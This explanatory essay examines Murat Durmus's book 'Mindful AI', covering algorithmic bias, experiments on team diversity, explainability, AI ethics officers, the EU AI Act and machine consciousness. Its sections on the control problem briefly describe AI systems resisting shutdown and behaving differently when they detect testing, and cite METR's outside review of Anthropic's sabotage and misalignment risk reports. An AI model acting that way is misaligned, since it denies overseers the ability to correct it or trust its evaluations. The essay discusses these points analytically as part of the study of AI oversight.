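# Murat Durmus's "Mindful AI": its claims about ethics, humanity and artificial intelligence

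## What is "Mindful AI", and who wrote it?

*Mindful AI* by Murat Durmus, subtitled *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, is a collection of aphorisms, short essays and articles about artificial intelligence (AI). Durmus, who runs an AI company in Frankfurt am Main, Germany, published it himself in October 2022. Aphorisms, self-contained thoughts of one or a few sentences, fill roughly the first third of the book. The rest contains a short history of the field, essays on what AI is, articles on subjects such as regulation, jobs, crime and machine consciousness, and a glossary. An American consultant was already promoting "mindful AI" in 2020 as a way of planning AI products around the people they affect, whereas Durmus's use of "mindful" is closer to a warning.

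### Durmus and AISOMA

Durmus is the founder and CEO of AISOMA, a firm that develops AI software and advises other companies on using it. *Murat Durmus*, a profile on the business-expert site Thinkers360, dates the founding to July 2017. AISOMA builds models that predict likely events from past data or recommend how to respond to them. Clutch, a directory for companies seeking contractors, lists a staff of two to nine, a minimum project size of $5,000 and hourly rates of $100 to $149. AISOMA's own description of its services, quoted in the startup database Motherbase, includes computer vision and the fine-tuning of large language models (further training of text-generating systems for a particular use).

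Durmus devotes most of his time outside the business to philosophy and to AI's effects on society, according to the author's note in an earlier book. The articles Thinkers360 lists for him from 2019 to 2021 cover fairness toolkits and data ethics as well as corporate AI strategy and 5G networks.

Durmus therefore sells the technology he warns about. In February 2020 he urged businesses to embrace machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote), and predicted that companies with no plans to do so would lose their place in the market. In the book, he holds that people should not let AI "interfere fully in our lives" until there is a satisfactory way to control it. These positions are compatible, since businesses can adopt machine learning without letting AI interfere fully in people's lives. His work gives him a close view of how firms adopt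 AI, but also a commercial reason to present it as too important to ignore.

### Publication and origin

Goodreads' *MINDFUL AI* (2022) lists the Kindle edition as published on October 25, 2022, and Bookswagon's *Mindful AI* lists the paperback a day later. Both have 202 pages. Durmus self-published the book through Amazon under the imprint "Independently Published", so no publishing house selected it or vouched for its claims. An ebook is also sold under the subtitle alone. On its sales page, Leanpub's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Durmus describes the contents as mainly his thoughts, quotes, essays and illustrations from the last few years.

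"Mindful AI" appeared about a month before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought text-generating AI into everyday use. The book's glossary has 17 headings, including supervised learning, reinforcement learning, superintelligence and the Turing test, but none for language models or generative AI.

The title page also carries the label "THE AI THOUGHT BOOK Reloaded", meaning that the 2022 volume reworks *The AI Thought Book*, an ebook Durmus published in March 2021. Thinkers360's list of contents for the earlier book includes the same eight groups of aphorisms in the same order, the three essays, the history, the glossary, the list of recent achievements and a piece on AI and crime. The main structural change is a section of eight articles, into which Durmus moved the crime piece from an appendix. Some of the other articles were also older. Durmus had posted "Employment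 and Skills in the Age of AI" in December 2019 and an article on whether companies need a chief AI ethics officer in February 2020.

Durmus says in the preface that he had been writing short thoughts on AI for some years and had no plan to collect them until reactions on social media and requests from friends persuaded him. His model is the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, which he devoured as a boy and which still inspires him more than 20 years later. He writes that quotes are like "thought drops" that can give insights a hundred books cannot. The preface is dated October 2022, but its account of an author who had not thought of writing a book on AI fits the 2021 volume better than a reworking of it, and advertising for the 2021 volume already used the comparison with drops. For Durmus, the book has served its purpose if readers find inspiration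 in it or look at AI from different angles.

### How the book is built

The page numbers in the table of contents give the proportions.

| Part | First page | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and quotes (the aphorisms) | 1 | 72 |
| A brief history of AI | 73 | 10 |
| Three essays | 83 | 18 |
| Eight articles | 101 | 40 |
| Epilogue | 141 | 6 |
| Achievements in AI since 2010 | 147 | 30 |
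| Glossary | 177 | about 14 |

Ethics is the largest group of aphorisms, with 20 pages, followed by AI in general with 16 and education and work with eight. Explainable AI, data and business, society, and a miscellany called "Mix" have six pages each, and philosophy has four. The page counts make this part of the book seem longer than it is, because many of the pages are nearly empty. The first has two short sentences, in which Durmus confesses to the "terrible thing" of having demystified AI.

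The longer pieces vary widely in length. "The Criminal Potential of Artificial Intelligence" takes up 17 of the 40 pages of articles, while the case for regulating AI takes up three and the question of whether AI can be conscious takes up two. The essay "Duplication versus Simulation", on the difference between reproducing a process and modeling it, is six pages long. The history, achievements and glossary sections together make up more than a quarter of the book, so it includes a small reference work along with the reflections.

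### The aphorism as a form of argument

An aphorism can present a familiar idea in a new way, and it is short enough to remember and repeat. In one of his better ones, Durmus distinguishes correlation from causation in two sentences. He writes that a system should not stop at recognizing that two data points are connected, and must also determine why one affects the other. A program might correctly find that people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but taking away their lighters would not prevent the cancer.

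The form has no space to answer the questions a skeptic would have here. One is how a program can find causes, when the same data usually fit several causal explanations and someone has to run an experiment or add an assumption to choose between them. Another is whether a program always needs to find causes, since a shop can use the weather forecast to order ice cream without a theory of the weather.

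Other entries are harder to assess because they can mean several things. Durmus writes that "AI is a branch of philosophy and not of computer science" and gives no reasons. Taken literally this is false, since people make AI systems by writing and training programs. He may mean that the deepest questions about intelligence are philosophical, which many computer scientists would grant, but then "not of computer science" claims too much. On the same page he calls AI "not a revolutionary but a transforming technology" and, a few lines later, compares it to a tsunami, without explaining how the two descriptions fit together.

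Marcus Aurelius wrote the *Meditations* to remind himself of Stoic teachings whose arguments he had already studied and accepted, but Durmus writes for strangers who may not already agree with him. In some entries that run to a paragraph or more, including those on bias and the control of AI, he begins to give reasons. His one-line entries are best treated as claims that still need a defense.

### What "mindful" means

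The word "mindful" appears twice in the opening pages, both times in a warning about AI. Directly after the preface, Durmus writes, "Be Mindful with Artificial Intelligence, otherwise, it will overtake you one day". He also compares AI to "a Tsunami that threatens to flood us if we are not mindful", a line he reused from the 2021 book, as Goodreads' *The AI Thought Book Quotes* shows. Both lines present AI as an outside threat and ask everybody ("you" and "us") to be mindful. Being mindful here seems to mean something like staying alert, but neither line explains what an alert person would do differently.

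The much tidier description on Bookswagon defines mindful AI as designing and building AI systems with awareness of their ethical, moral and societal implications. This includes fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for human rights, as well as checking systems for bias and unintended consequences. According to the description, this approach earns public trust. In this version, developers and organizations are the ones who need to be mindful, and AI is what they build.

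These ideas are different, and someone can satisfy one without the other. A bank whose lending software is fair, transparent and accountable meets the bookseller's definition, but it has done nothing to stop AI from overtaking anyone. A person who heeds Durmus's warning about the tsunami by refusing to use AI at all doesn't meet that definition, because they haven't built anything.

The definition of "mindful AI" is not in the book's preface, no chapter or article has the phrase as its heading, and the glossary does not list it. Goodreads and Leanpub also omit the definition, and advertise the book with a passage on how far technology has run ahead of ethics. An article or the epilogue could still contain a similar sentence, but someone probably wrote the definition to sell the book. That was quite possibly Durmus, since self-publishing authors usually supply their own sales copy. The definition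 fairly describes the ethics chapters, but it is probably advertising rather than a statement of Durmus's doctrine.

It also resembles what others had been calling mindful AI for some time. Jeremy Kahn (2020), in *Could “Mindful A.I.” be the key to successful A.I.?*, a column for *Fortune*, reported the views of Ahmer Inam, then chief AI officer at the consulting firm Pactera Edge. Inam thought so many corporate AI projects fail because companies adopt the technology for bad reasons, such as a rush to cut costs or a fear of falling behind competitors. He wanted companies to be deliberate about an AI product's purpose and the emotions it should evoke. He also said the product must address a real human need, earn the trust of everyone with a stake in it, and be ethical in both its data and its use.

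Unlike Durmus's warnings, this has practical consequences that a company could act on or reject. Kahn said that projects take longer, teams need people from outside engineering, and firms should be wary of ready-made models whose training data they cannot inspect. His example was a set of a million faces that IBM released in 2019 to make facial recognition work better for people of all backgrounds. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo site Flickr without their owners' permission, so developers who used the set to make their systems fairer took on a new ethical problem.

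Inam did not invent the phrase. Kahn gave most of the credit to De Kai, a professor at Berkeley, and Ovetta Sampson, a creative director at Microsoft (he spelled her first name "Orvetta"). Erin Malone's *Ovetta Sampson's Call for More Human AI* reprints Sampson's 2018 ethics manifesto, which begins with the demand to put humans first but does not contain the words "mindful AI". Inam's current biography, XPRIZE's *Ahmer Inam*, describes him as co-creator of the "Mindful AI framework". Pactera Edge, which later changed its name to Centific, turned the idea into a product line. Centific's *Why Healthcare AI Must Be Mindful* offers clients a "Mindful AI Canvas" for planning products and a development method called FUEL. Durmus credits none of these people in his preface, and since "mindful" is an ordinary word, he may well have chosen it independently.

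### Terms the book relies on

*Algorithmic bias* is systematic unfairness in a computer system's outputs toward some people or groups. Suppose a bank trains a program on twenty years of its own lending decisions. If its loan officers rejected applicants from certain districts more often than their finances warranted, the program will learn that pattern and repeat it. Deleting the applicants' addresses may not help, because other details, such as the school they attended, can reveal the district. Fairness also depends on how a system is used. Kahn noted that even a flawless facial recognition system might be unethical if used for a biased policing strategy.

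*Explainable AI*, or XAI, refers to methods that let people see why an AI system produced a given output. In a 2020 post that Thinkers360 reproduces, Durmus contrasted it with the "black box", a system whose own designers cannot explain a particular decision. One common method is to change the inputs one at a time and see which changes alter the result. Another is to use a model simple enough for a person to read from start to finish. An explanation can show that the bank's program refused a loan because of the applicant's district, but it doesn't settle whether that was a good reason.

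The *AI control problem* is the problem of keeping a very capable AI system doing what people intend and open to correction. This is hard partly because people struggle to state what they want without leaving gaps. It is also hard because a system that pursues almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone shuts it down, so a capable enough system could resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to.

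*Strong AI* and *weak AI* each have two meanings. In his glossary, Durmus equates strong AI with artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, and uses weak AI for systems limited to particular tasks. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the pair in 1980, used strong AI for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and weak AI for the thesis that computers are useful tools for studying minds. A machine could do every job a human can and still have no inner life. It would count as strong AI under Durmus's definition, but Searle would not have accepted it as evidence for his thesis.

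## What does the book say about using AI responsibly?

Durmus's central claim about ethics is that technology is "far ahead" of ethical and philosophical interpretation. He finds this disturbing and writes on Leanpub, "We need to close this gap as soon as possible." In a post titled "MINDFUL AI", he also complains that the ethics work of large technology companies looks like tokenism.

This claim is doubtful if it is about how much people have thought about AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might pursue goals their makers had not intended, and by 2022 researchers had proposed many definitions of fairness for algorithms, some of which conflicted. The longest entry in the book's glossary, at about three pages, covers the European ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group published in 2019. The claim is stronger if Durmus means that companies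 use AI systems without acting on what ethicists have already worked out, and his charge of tokenism suggests that he does, at least in part.

### Bias in people and in algorithms

Durmus treats prejudiced people and biased algorithms as two forms of the same problem and says both are "already wreaking havoc". Education and persuasion may work on people, and engineers can try various techniques on algorithms, but so far, he writes, "We replace one evil with another." He proposes "clear and uniform ethical guidelines" that organizations must put into practice.

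In *Mindful AI*, Durmus grants algorithms one advantage: they have no ego and don't take correction personally. In his earlier *The AI Thought Book*, he treated their lack of feeling as a threat. In an aphorism quoted on Goodreads, he tells readers to fear "racist" algorithms more than racist people, "because they have no conscience and are much more effective".

Both thoughts can be true. An engineer can correct a biased lending program without having to persuade it, but the program also has no doubts that might stop it from refusing thousands of applicants. A prejudiced loan officer harms the people who come to one desk, while a bank can run one program on every applicant in the country, so its bias can affect all of them and a single correction can help them all. That correction depends on somebody checking the program and wanting to fix it, and the manager who bought it may be too proud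 to admit a fault. The aphorism is poor advice on whom to fear, since programs often learn their bias from records of what prejudiced people decided, and people choose whether to go on using them.

Durmus calls for uniform guidelines but doesn't discuss how tests of fairness can conflict. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) describes several statistical tests of fairness between groups. Statistical parity requires equal rates of favorable decisions, and equalized odds requires equal error rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply for loans, and the bank's program can tell exactly who would repay, 60 people in the first district and 30 in the second. If the bank lends only to those 90 people, it makes no errors and satisfies equalized odds, but it fails statistical parity because it approves 60% of one district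 and 30% of the other. Approving 45 people from each would achieve parity, but the bank would then turn away 15 people in the first district who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not.

The bank can only follow a guideline that specifies which of these definitions to use. De Souza Santos and colleagues note that the right choice depends heavily on what the system is for, so a single definition for lending, hiring and medicine would probably suit some of them badly. A uniform procedure is more realistic. Regulators could require every organization to state which definition it uses, defend the choice and publish the results.

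### Diverse teams as a remedy

In *The AI Thought Book*, Durmus calls team diversity the easiest way to reduce bias and one of the most effective. He makes a weaker claim in *Mindful AI*, that varied data sets are not enough and teams should also become more diverse. Unlike most of his claims, the idea that diverse teams reduce bias can be tested by experiment.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, recruited about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them from a university training course and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's math performance from the kind of biographical details found in a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

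- The first group received training data from an unrepresentative sample. Employers often face this problem, because they learn how well people perform only if they hire them.
- The second group received data without this flaw.
- The third group received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth group received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

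Flawed data was the main cause of biased predictions. Better data helped directly, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it ignored its advice and wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

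Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities or low scorers on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's, because two men's programs were more likely to make similar errors. If the errors of two programs have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Perfectly correlated errors (ρ = 1) leave the variance unchanged, and uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0) halve it. Averaging reduces only the scatter of the errors, so if both programs underrate women by five points, their average does too.

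The experiment does not fully rule out Durmus's view. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers formed "teams" afterward by averaging the engineers' predictions, so no engineer could object to a colleague's plan. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, which makes the finding about minorities weaker than the one about women.

In a more recent experiment, participants could talk to each other. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, gave 27 pairs of software students a list of 24 proposed features for a bank's loan system. Eight features would promote fairness, eight would endanger it and eight were neutral. The pairs rated each feature from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both identified as heterosexual.

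| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Total fair choices (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clearly wrong choices (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs were better at rejecting unfair features and worse at promoting fair ones, for a net advantage of 0.42 choices out of 16. Magalhães and colleagues considered the sample too small to test whether such a gap could be due to chance. They also chose sexual orientation as the dividing line after the task, when the questionnaires showed that this would give two groups of similar size. This is a reason to run a larger study, and the numbers don't support the verb "promotes" in the title.

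Practitioners are more confident. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 people from four AI teams at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped expose bias and brought empathy to the work, among other benefits. The researchers recorded these beliefs but did not measure whether the resulting systems were fairer. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also lists homogeneous teams as a warning sign of bias.

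The word "easiest" is also hard to defend. In an IBM survey, 68% of companies agreed that a diverse workforce is important for reducing bias in AI, yet women were 5.4 times less common on their AI teams than in their workforces as a whole. Companies may lack the will to diversify their teams, but a remedy that most of them endorse and few have applied is not easy. On the present evidence, a bank worried about bias should first fix its data. A more diverse team also helps, particularly if its members are free to object.

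### Explanations and what people make of them

Another line in *The AI Thought Book* distinguishes explaining an AI system from interpreting the explanation "rightly (for the good of society)". Durmus's phrase treats interpreting an explanation accurately and interpreting it for society's benefit as the same thing, but people can fail at either one.

One mistake is to misread the facts. Suppose an auditor changes the district on a loan application, sees the same decision and concludes that the program does not use the applicant's location. The auditor is wrong if the program has been inferring the district from the applicant's school. Cowgill and colleagues used this type of check when they had programs assess pairs of candidates who differed only in gender. The check is valuable and hard to run on a human recruiter, but it would miss a program that lowers people's scores for a career break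 that women take more often than men.

The other mistake is about values, and a more accurate explanation won't correct it. One feature in the student experiment would have flagged applicants from low-income neighborhoods for extra scrutiny. Anyone can understand that rule without special tools, but people can still disagree about whether a bank should use it. One pair of students said they had prioritized "what maximizes profit", while another found it easy to reject any discriminatory feature.

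Durmus's phrase "for the good of society" doesn't settle such disputes, because he doesn't say who judges what that good is. The bank usually sees the explanation first and has an interest in reading it generously. A rejected applicant may also care more about whether the bank treated them fairly than about the good of society.

### Company power and the ethics officer

Durmus lists corporate power among AI's current problems. He writes that a few "Big-Techs" dominate the field and that AI is increasingly becoming an instrument of power. Oddly, he goes on to mention harm to AI itself but says nothing there about harm to people, which is easy to foresee. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so others build on their products and inherit their choices. The same companies write many of the guidelines for responsible AI, which critics see as a way to prevent legislation.

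One test of whether a company's ethics work is tokenism is whether it could ever put the company at a disadvantage. Outside review demands more of a company than publishing principles, which demands almost nothing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviews risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage. METR (2026) published its own assessment and undertook to update it if later changes to the public report materially affected its opinions. Inviting published criticism would be risky for a company that only wanted to keep up appearances. Still, Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, and METR has no power to stop a release.

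The same question applies to an ethics officer inside a company. Durmus discusses the role in a five-page article, "Do Companies need a Chief AI-Ethics Officer?" Minevich and Rossi (2021) answered yes in *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer*, arguing that somebody has to put a company's values into practice across all its divisions, and that this person needs to know AI, social science and business strategy.

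Deloitte's *Does your company need a Chief AI Ethics Officer* adds regulatory compliance, philosophy, psychology and sociology to the requirements for the role, and calls it a mistake to think that one person can cover them all. A writer for Data Science Central objects even to a team of officers if it acts as gatekeeper for all ethical questions, and wants companies to have something more actionable, as they do for privacy.

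The objection about expertise is less serious than it looks, because an ethics officer could lead a staff of specialists, just as a chief financial officer doesn't personally understand every tax rule. Authority is the harder problem. Experts who spoke to Computer Weekly said the ethics officer should report to the chief executive, the board or its risk committee, and have the power to pause any model that endangers fairness or safety. An ethics officer without that power is an example of the tokenism Durmus complains about.

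Few companies have appointed a chief AI ethics officer. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who took that role at the company Lucid in 2014, wrote ten years later in The Innovator's *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer* that far too few organizations had followed. The role makes sense mainly for large companies. A firm as small as AISOMA would have to make ethics part of somebody's existing job.

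### Regulation

When Durmus included the article "Why we need to Regulate the use of AI Technologies" in the book, the European Commission had already proposed the European Union's AI Act, in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In *AI Act*, the Commission describes the law as the first legal framework for AI anywhere.

Much of the Act follows the approach in Durmus's title and regulates how AI is used. It lists eight categories of high-risk use, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Organizations that build or use AI for these purposes must manage its risks, govern the data and provide for human oversight. The bank's lending program would fall under these rules once they apply. The duties are unchanged, but in 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for the eight categories by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the deadline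 for some other high-risk systems to August 2028, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A company can't escape the coming duties by buying its software. Mills explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) that a business takes on a provider's obligations if it puts someone else's system to a high-risk use.

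Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time to fix it. Someone who shares Durmus's worries would have the opposite complaint, that people will go without the Act's main protections for another year. The dates support his central claim quite well. More than six and a half years will have passed between the Commission's proposal and the start of the main high-risk duties, and ChatGPT appeared less than two years into that period.

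### Work and crime

Durmus devotes five pages of the book to "Employment and Skills in the Age of AI." Economists have since collected better evidence on the subject. According to the IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026), one in ten job postings in advanced economies asks for at least one new skill, compared with one in 20 in emerging markets, and information technology accounts for more than half of this demand. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) found that vacancies asking for AI skills offer higher pay. But they also linked the spread of those skills to lower employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work and adds little to what the worker does, and young people are at particular risk.

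In *AI is Much More Than Technology*, Durmus predicts that graduates in philosophy and ethics "will be in high demand" to examine AI from a human perspective. The IMF's figures offer little support for this, since the new demand is mostly for technical skills. Laws such as the AI Act will create some work for people who can assess fairness and risk, though employers may prefer to give it to lawyers and engineers.

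"The Criminal Potential of Artificial Intelligence" is by far the longest article in the book, and the subject justifies its length. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, describes criminals using AI to work more efficiently, reach more victims and hide what they do. AI also lets people enter illegal markets they previously lacked the skills for. Lawmakers have begun to respond to particular abuses. Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the 2026 changes to the Act delayed some rules, simplified others for smaller organizations, and extended its restrictions to non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse.

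### The condition on control

Durmus's most demanding claim is that AI should not fully enter people's lives until someone has satisfactorily solved the control problem. In 2022, he thought that people underestimated the problem and that there was "still a long way to go".

To apply this condition, people would need to agree on what counts as a solution. Good behavior in tests is not enough, because a system may behave differently when the stakes are real or when it can tell it is being tested. People would also need to decide when AI has entered "fully" into their lives. And they would need to make every developer wait, because a company that holds back alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Durmus cited this competitive pressure when he urged businesses to adopt machine learning.

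By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and nobody had solved the control problem. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

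Durmus doesn't define "fully", so it is unclear whether the world has broken his rule. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes can stop tomorrow, but a hospital or power company that has reorganized itself around AI cannot. Since AI enters people's lives gradually, a rule with a single threshold gives no guidance until it is too late to follow it. A graded rule would be more useful, with people giving a system only as much authority as the evidence about its behavior can justify. Even that would be hard to follow because, by METR's reasoning, reassurance based on what models cannot do weakens as they become more capable.

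## What does the book say about minds and machines?

Durmus's boldest claim about the nature of AI is that it is "a branch of philosophy and not of computer science".

### Is AI a branch of philosophy?

Philosophers asked whether a machine could think long before anybody built a computer. Many of AI's core techniques also come from philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. One is first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts such as "every loan has a borrower" and working out what follows from them.

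People working in AI have described it differently. McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist who gave AI its name, defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". The epigraph to his text, adapted from T. H. Huxley, conflicts even more with Durmus's view: dead philosophies lie around the cradle of every science like the snakes that the infant Hercules strangled. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, almost reverses Durmus's aphorism by placing AI within computer science, as the study of how much of cognition, if any, a computer could carry out. A philosopher could have posed that question, and Rapaport belongs to both a philosophy and a computer science department. But showing that some part of cognition is computable requires an algorithm that carries it out.

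The aphorism leaves out this work. A philosopher can ask whether a translation program understands the sentences it translates, but measuring how often it mistranslates them requires tests, and reducing the errors requires data, chips and electricity. Durmus knows these engineering problems well. Eight pages after the aphorism, he complains that many AI systems are inefficient and need a lot of energy, and that the world still generates too little usable real-time data. In a 2020 post listed by Thinkers360, he compared deep learning to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut.

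A page later he calls AI "highly interdisciplinary", which is a better description but hard to reconcile with the aphorism. A field that draws on several disciplines can hardly exclude the one whose members build its products. The glossary also has a separate entry on the philosophy of AI, which would be odd if AI were already philosophy.

### Correlation and cause

Durmus's demand that a system "must ask why one point affects another" involves both disciplines. The cigarette lighter example shows what a system would need to meet that demand. Suppose a researcher has records for 2,000 people, half of them smokers.

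| Group | People | Lung cancer cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with a lighter | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Smokers without a lighter | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Nonsmokers with a lighter | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Nonsmokers without a lighter | 900 | 9 | 1% |

Of the 900 people who carry lighters, 81 (9%) have cancer, compared with 29 (2.6%) of the 1,100 who don't. A program given only data on lighters and cancer will find a strong connection. The connection disappears once the program separates smokers from nonsmokers, because within each group the cancer rate is the same with or without a lighter. If smoking leads people to carry lighters, confiscating every lighter would not prevent any of the 110 cases.

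The same table also fits the possibility that owning a lighter makes people more likely to take up smoking. In that case, if nobody had ever owned one, everybody would have faced the 2.6% rate, and there would have been about 53 cases. To choose between the two explanations, somebody would have to hand out lighters at random and see who starts smoking, or draw on what people already know about smokers.

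Durmus is right that finding a connection is not enough. But his aphorism assumes that one point does affect the other and that only the reason is missing, whereas in the first story lighters don't affect cancer at all.

A language model would probably answer the lighter question correctly because people have explained it often in print, but that wouldn't show it could find the cause in unfamiliar data. A better test would use invented quantities and include some tables that fit two explanations equally well, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell yet which is right.

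### Simulation and duplication

"Duplication versus Simulation" is the last of the book's three essays. The public sample leaves it out, and Thinkers360 lists no separate version, so only readers of the full book can tell which side Durmus takes. The distinction is best known from an argument Searle published in 1980.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out whatever characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer running the same program does nothing that Searle isn't doing, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. He later set out the reasoning in steps:

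1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A mind has thoughts that are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to make them about anything.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The story of the room is meant to establish the third step. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he held that minds result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. An artificial brain with the same causal powers as a real one might also think.

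Many critics replied that Searle is only one component of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second mind with which he has no contact. Our intuition that this is absurd is a poor guide to what would happen, because nobody has ever memorized rules on that scale.

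Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, also question the contrast between simulating and duplicating. Searle pointed out that a simulated fire burns nothing down. But a simulated pocket calculator that adds 7 and 5 does get 12, and a program that finds a valid proof has proved the theorem. A good enough simulation of calculation is calculation, because calculating is just getting from the question to the answer by suitable steps. The disagreement is therefore about whether understanding is more like arithmetic or more like fire. Playing chess seems to be like arithmetic, but feeling pain is a much harder case.

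Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, defines simulation and duplication in terms of scientific models. For Brinz, a scientific model is mathematics whose variables stand for measurable properties and whose rules stand for causal processes. A system simulates something if the system's own states match the mathematics. To duplicate it, the system must also have the measurable properties that the model describes and work by the same causal processes.

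One of his examples is a model of a forest fire in which 0 is empty ground, 1 is a tree and 2 is a burning tree. At each step a burning tree becomes empty ground and sets fire to any tree next to it. Shortened to a single row of six cells, the model might run like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 2 1 0 1 |
| 1 | 1 2 0 2 0 1 |
| 2 | 2 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The simulation correctly predicts that a gap will save the last tree, though no heat passes between the numbers in the computer. A second row of real trees that burned the same way would be a duplicate. Brinz also notes that the same mathematics could describe an infectious disease. Nothing in the numbers makes them about fire, a point close to Searle's third step.

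Searle never explained which causal powers an artificial brain would need. Brinz thinks a duplicate needs only the powers that matter for the phenomenon in question. It can't need all of the original's powers, because copying every power of a Chinese speaker's brain would mean copying the speaker's memories too, and nobody needs those to understand Chinese. He also thinks a duplicate can belong to a different natural kind from the original. He counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate even though it isn't a heart in the biological sense.

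This makes some kinds of computer hardware better candidates than others. Neuromorphic chips contain parts that behave physically somewhat like neurons and synapses. A memristor changes its conductivity according to the current through it, much as a synapse strengthens or weakens with use. Brinz argues that analog chips with memristors could duplicate neural structures, but only relative to simple models of what neurons compute.

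That qualification matters because we know what a heart has to do, but not which features of the brain a model of consciousness must include. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons with digital chips one by one, the person's experience would stay the same. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Brinz also cites, objects that a perfect stand-in for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate. Brinz's definitions clarify what the two disagree about but don't show who is right.

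Other writers have tried to avoid the choice. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Searle that he had in mind a third category, a "functionally equivalent" recreation of the brain, as HuffPost reported. Searle could ask which functions count. Vergauwen and González, in *On the Verisimilitude of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that simulating intelligence never duplicates it, and that a simulation succeeds if people believe it has. This is a strange standard, because an engineer could meet it by choosing people who are easier to persuade.

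### Consciousness and the singularity

*Mindful AI* has two-page articles titled "Can AI have a consciousness?" and "What is Singularity?" Neither is in the public sample, but Durmus has touched on the first subject elsewhere. In a 2019 interview listed by Thinkers360, he said that if an AI phrases things well, it makes little difference whether people know they are talking to a machine. He said the AI activates the right synapses, and that people are somewhat like automatons in this respect. He was explaining why insults from a robot hurt, which depends on the listener's mind and not on the robot's. He takes a loftier view of people in a later ebook, *Beyond the Algorithm*, where he writes of a "renaissance of human consciousness".

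A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and experts disagree about what this requires. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, describes global workspace theory as probably the leading scientific account. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once. Engineers could build that arrangement into software. In 2017, Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, and two colleagues argued that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

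The Ruhr University Bochum's *Can Consciousness Exist in a Computer Simulation?* (2024) reports the philosopher Wanja Wiese's view that brains and computers differ in their causal structure, including how they organize memory and processing, and that this may matter for consciousness. If he is right, a conventional computer could simulate a brain perfectly without being conscious, while a neuromorphic chip might be more likely to be conscious.

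Better behavior from AI systems won't settle this question, because both sides can accept that a machine talks exactly like a person and still disagree. Schwitzgebel thinks that experts don't know the answer and that society won't either. Two pages are enough to explain why the question is open, but not to defend a yes or no answer.
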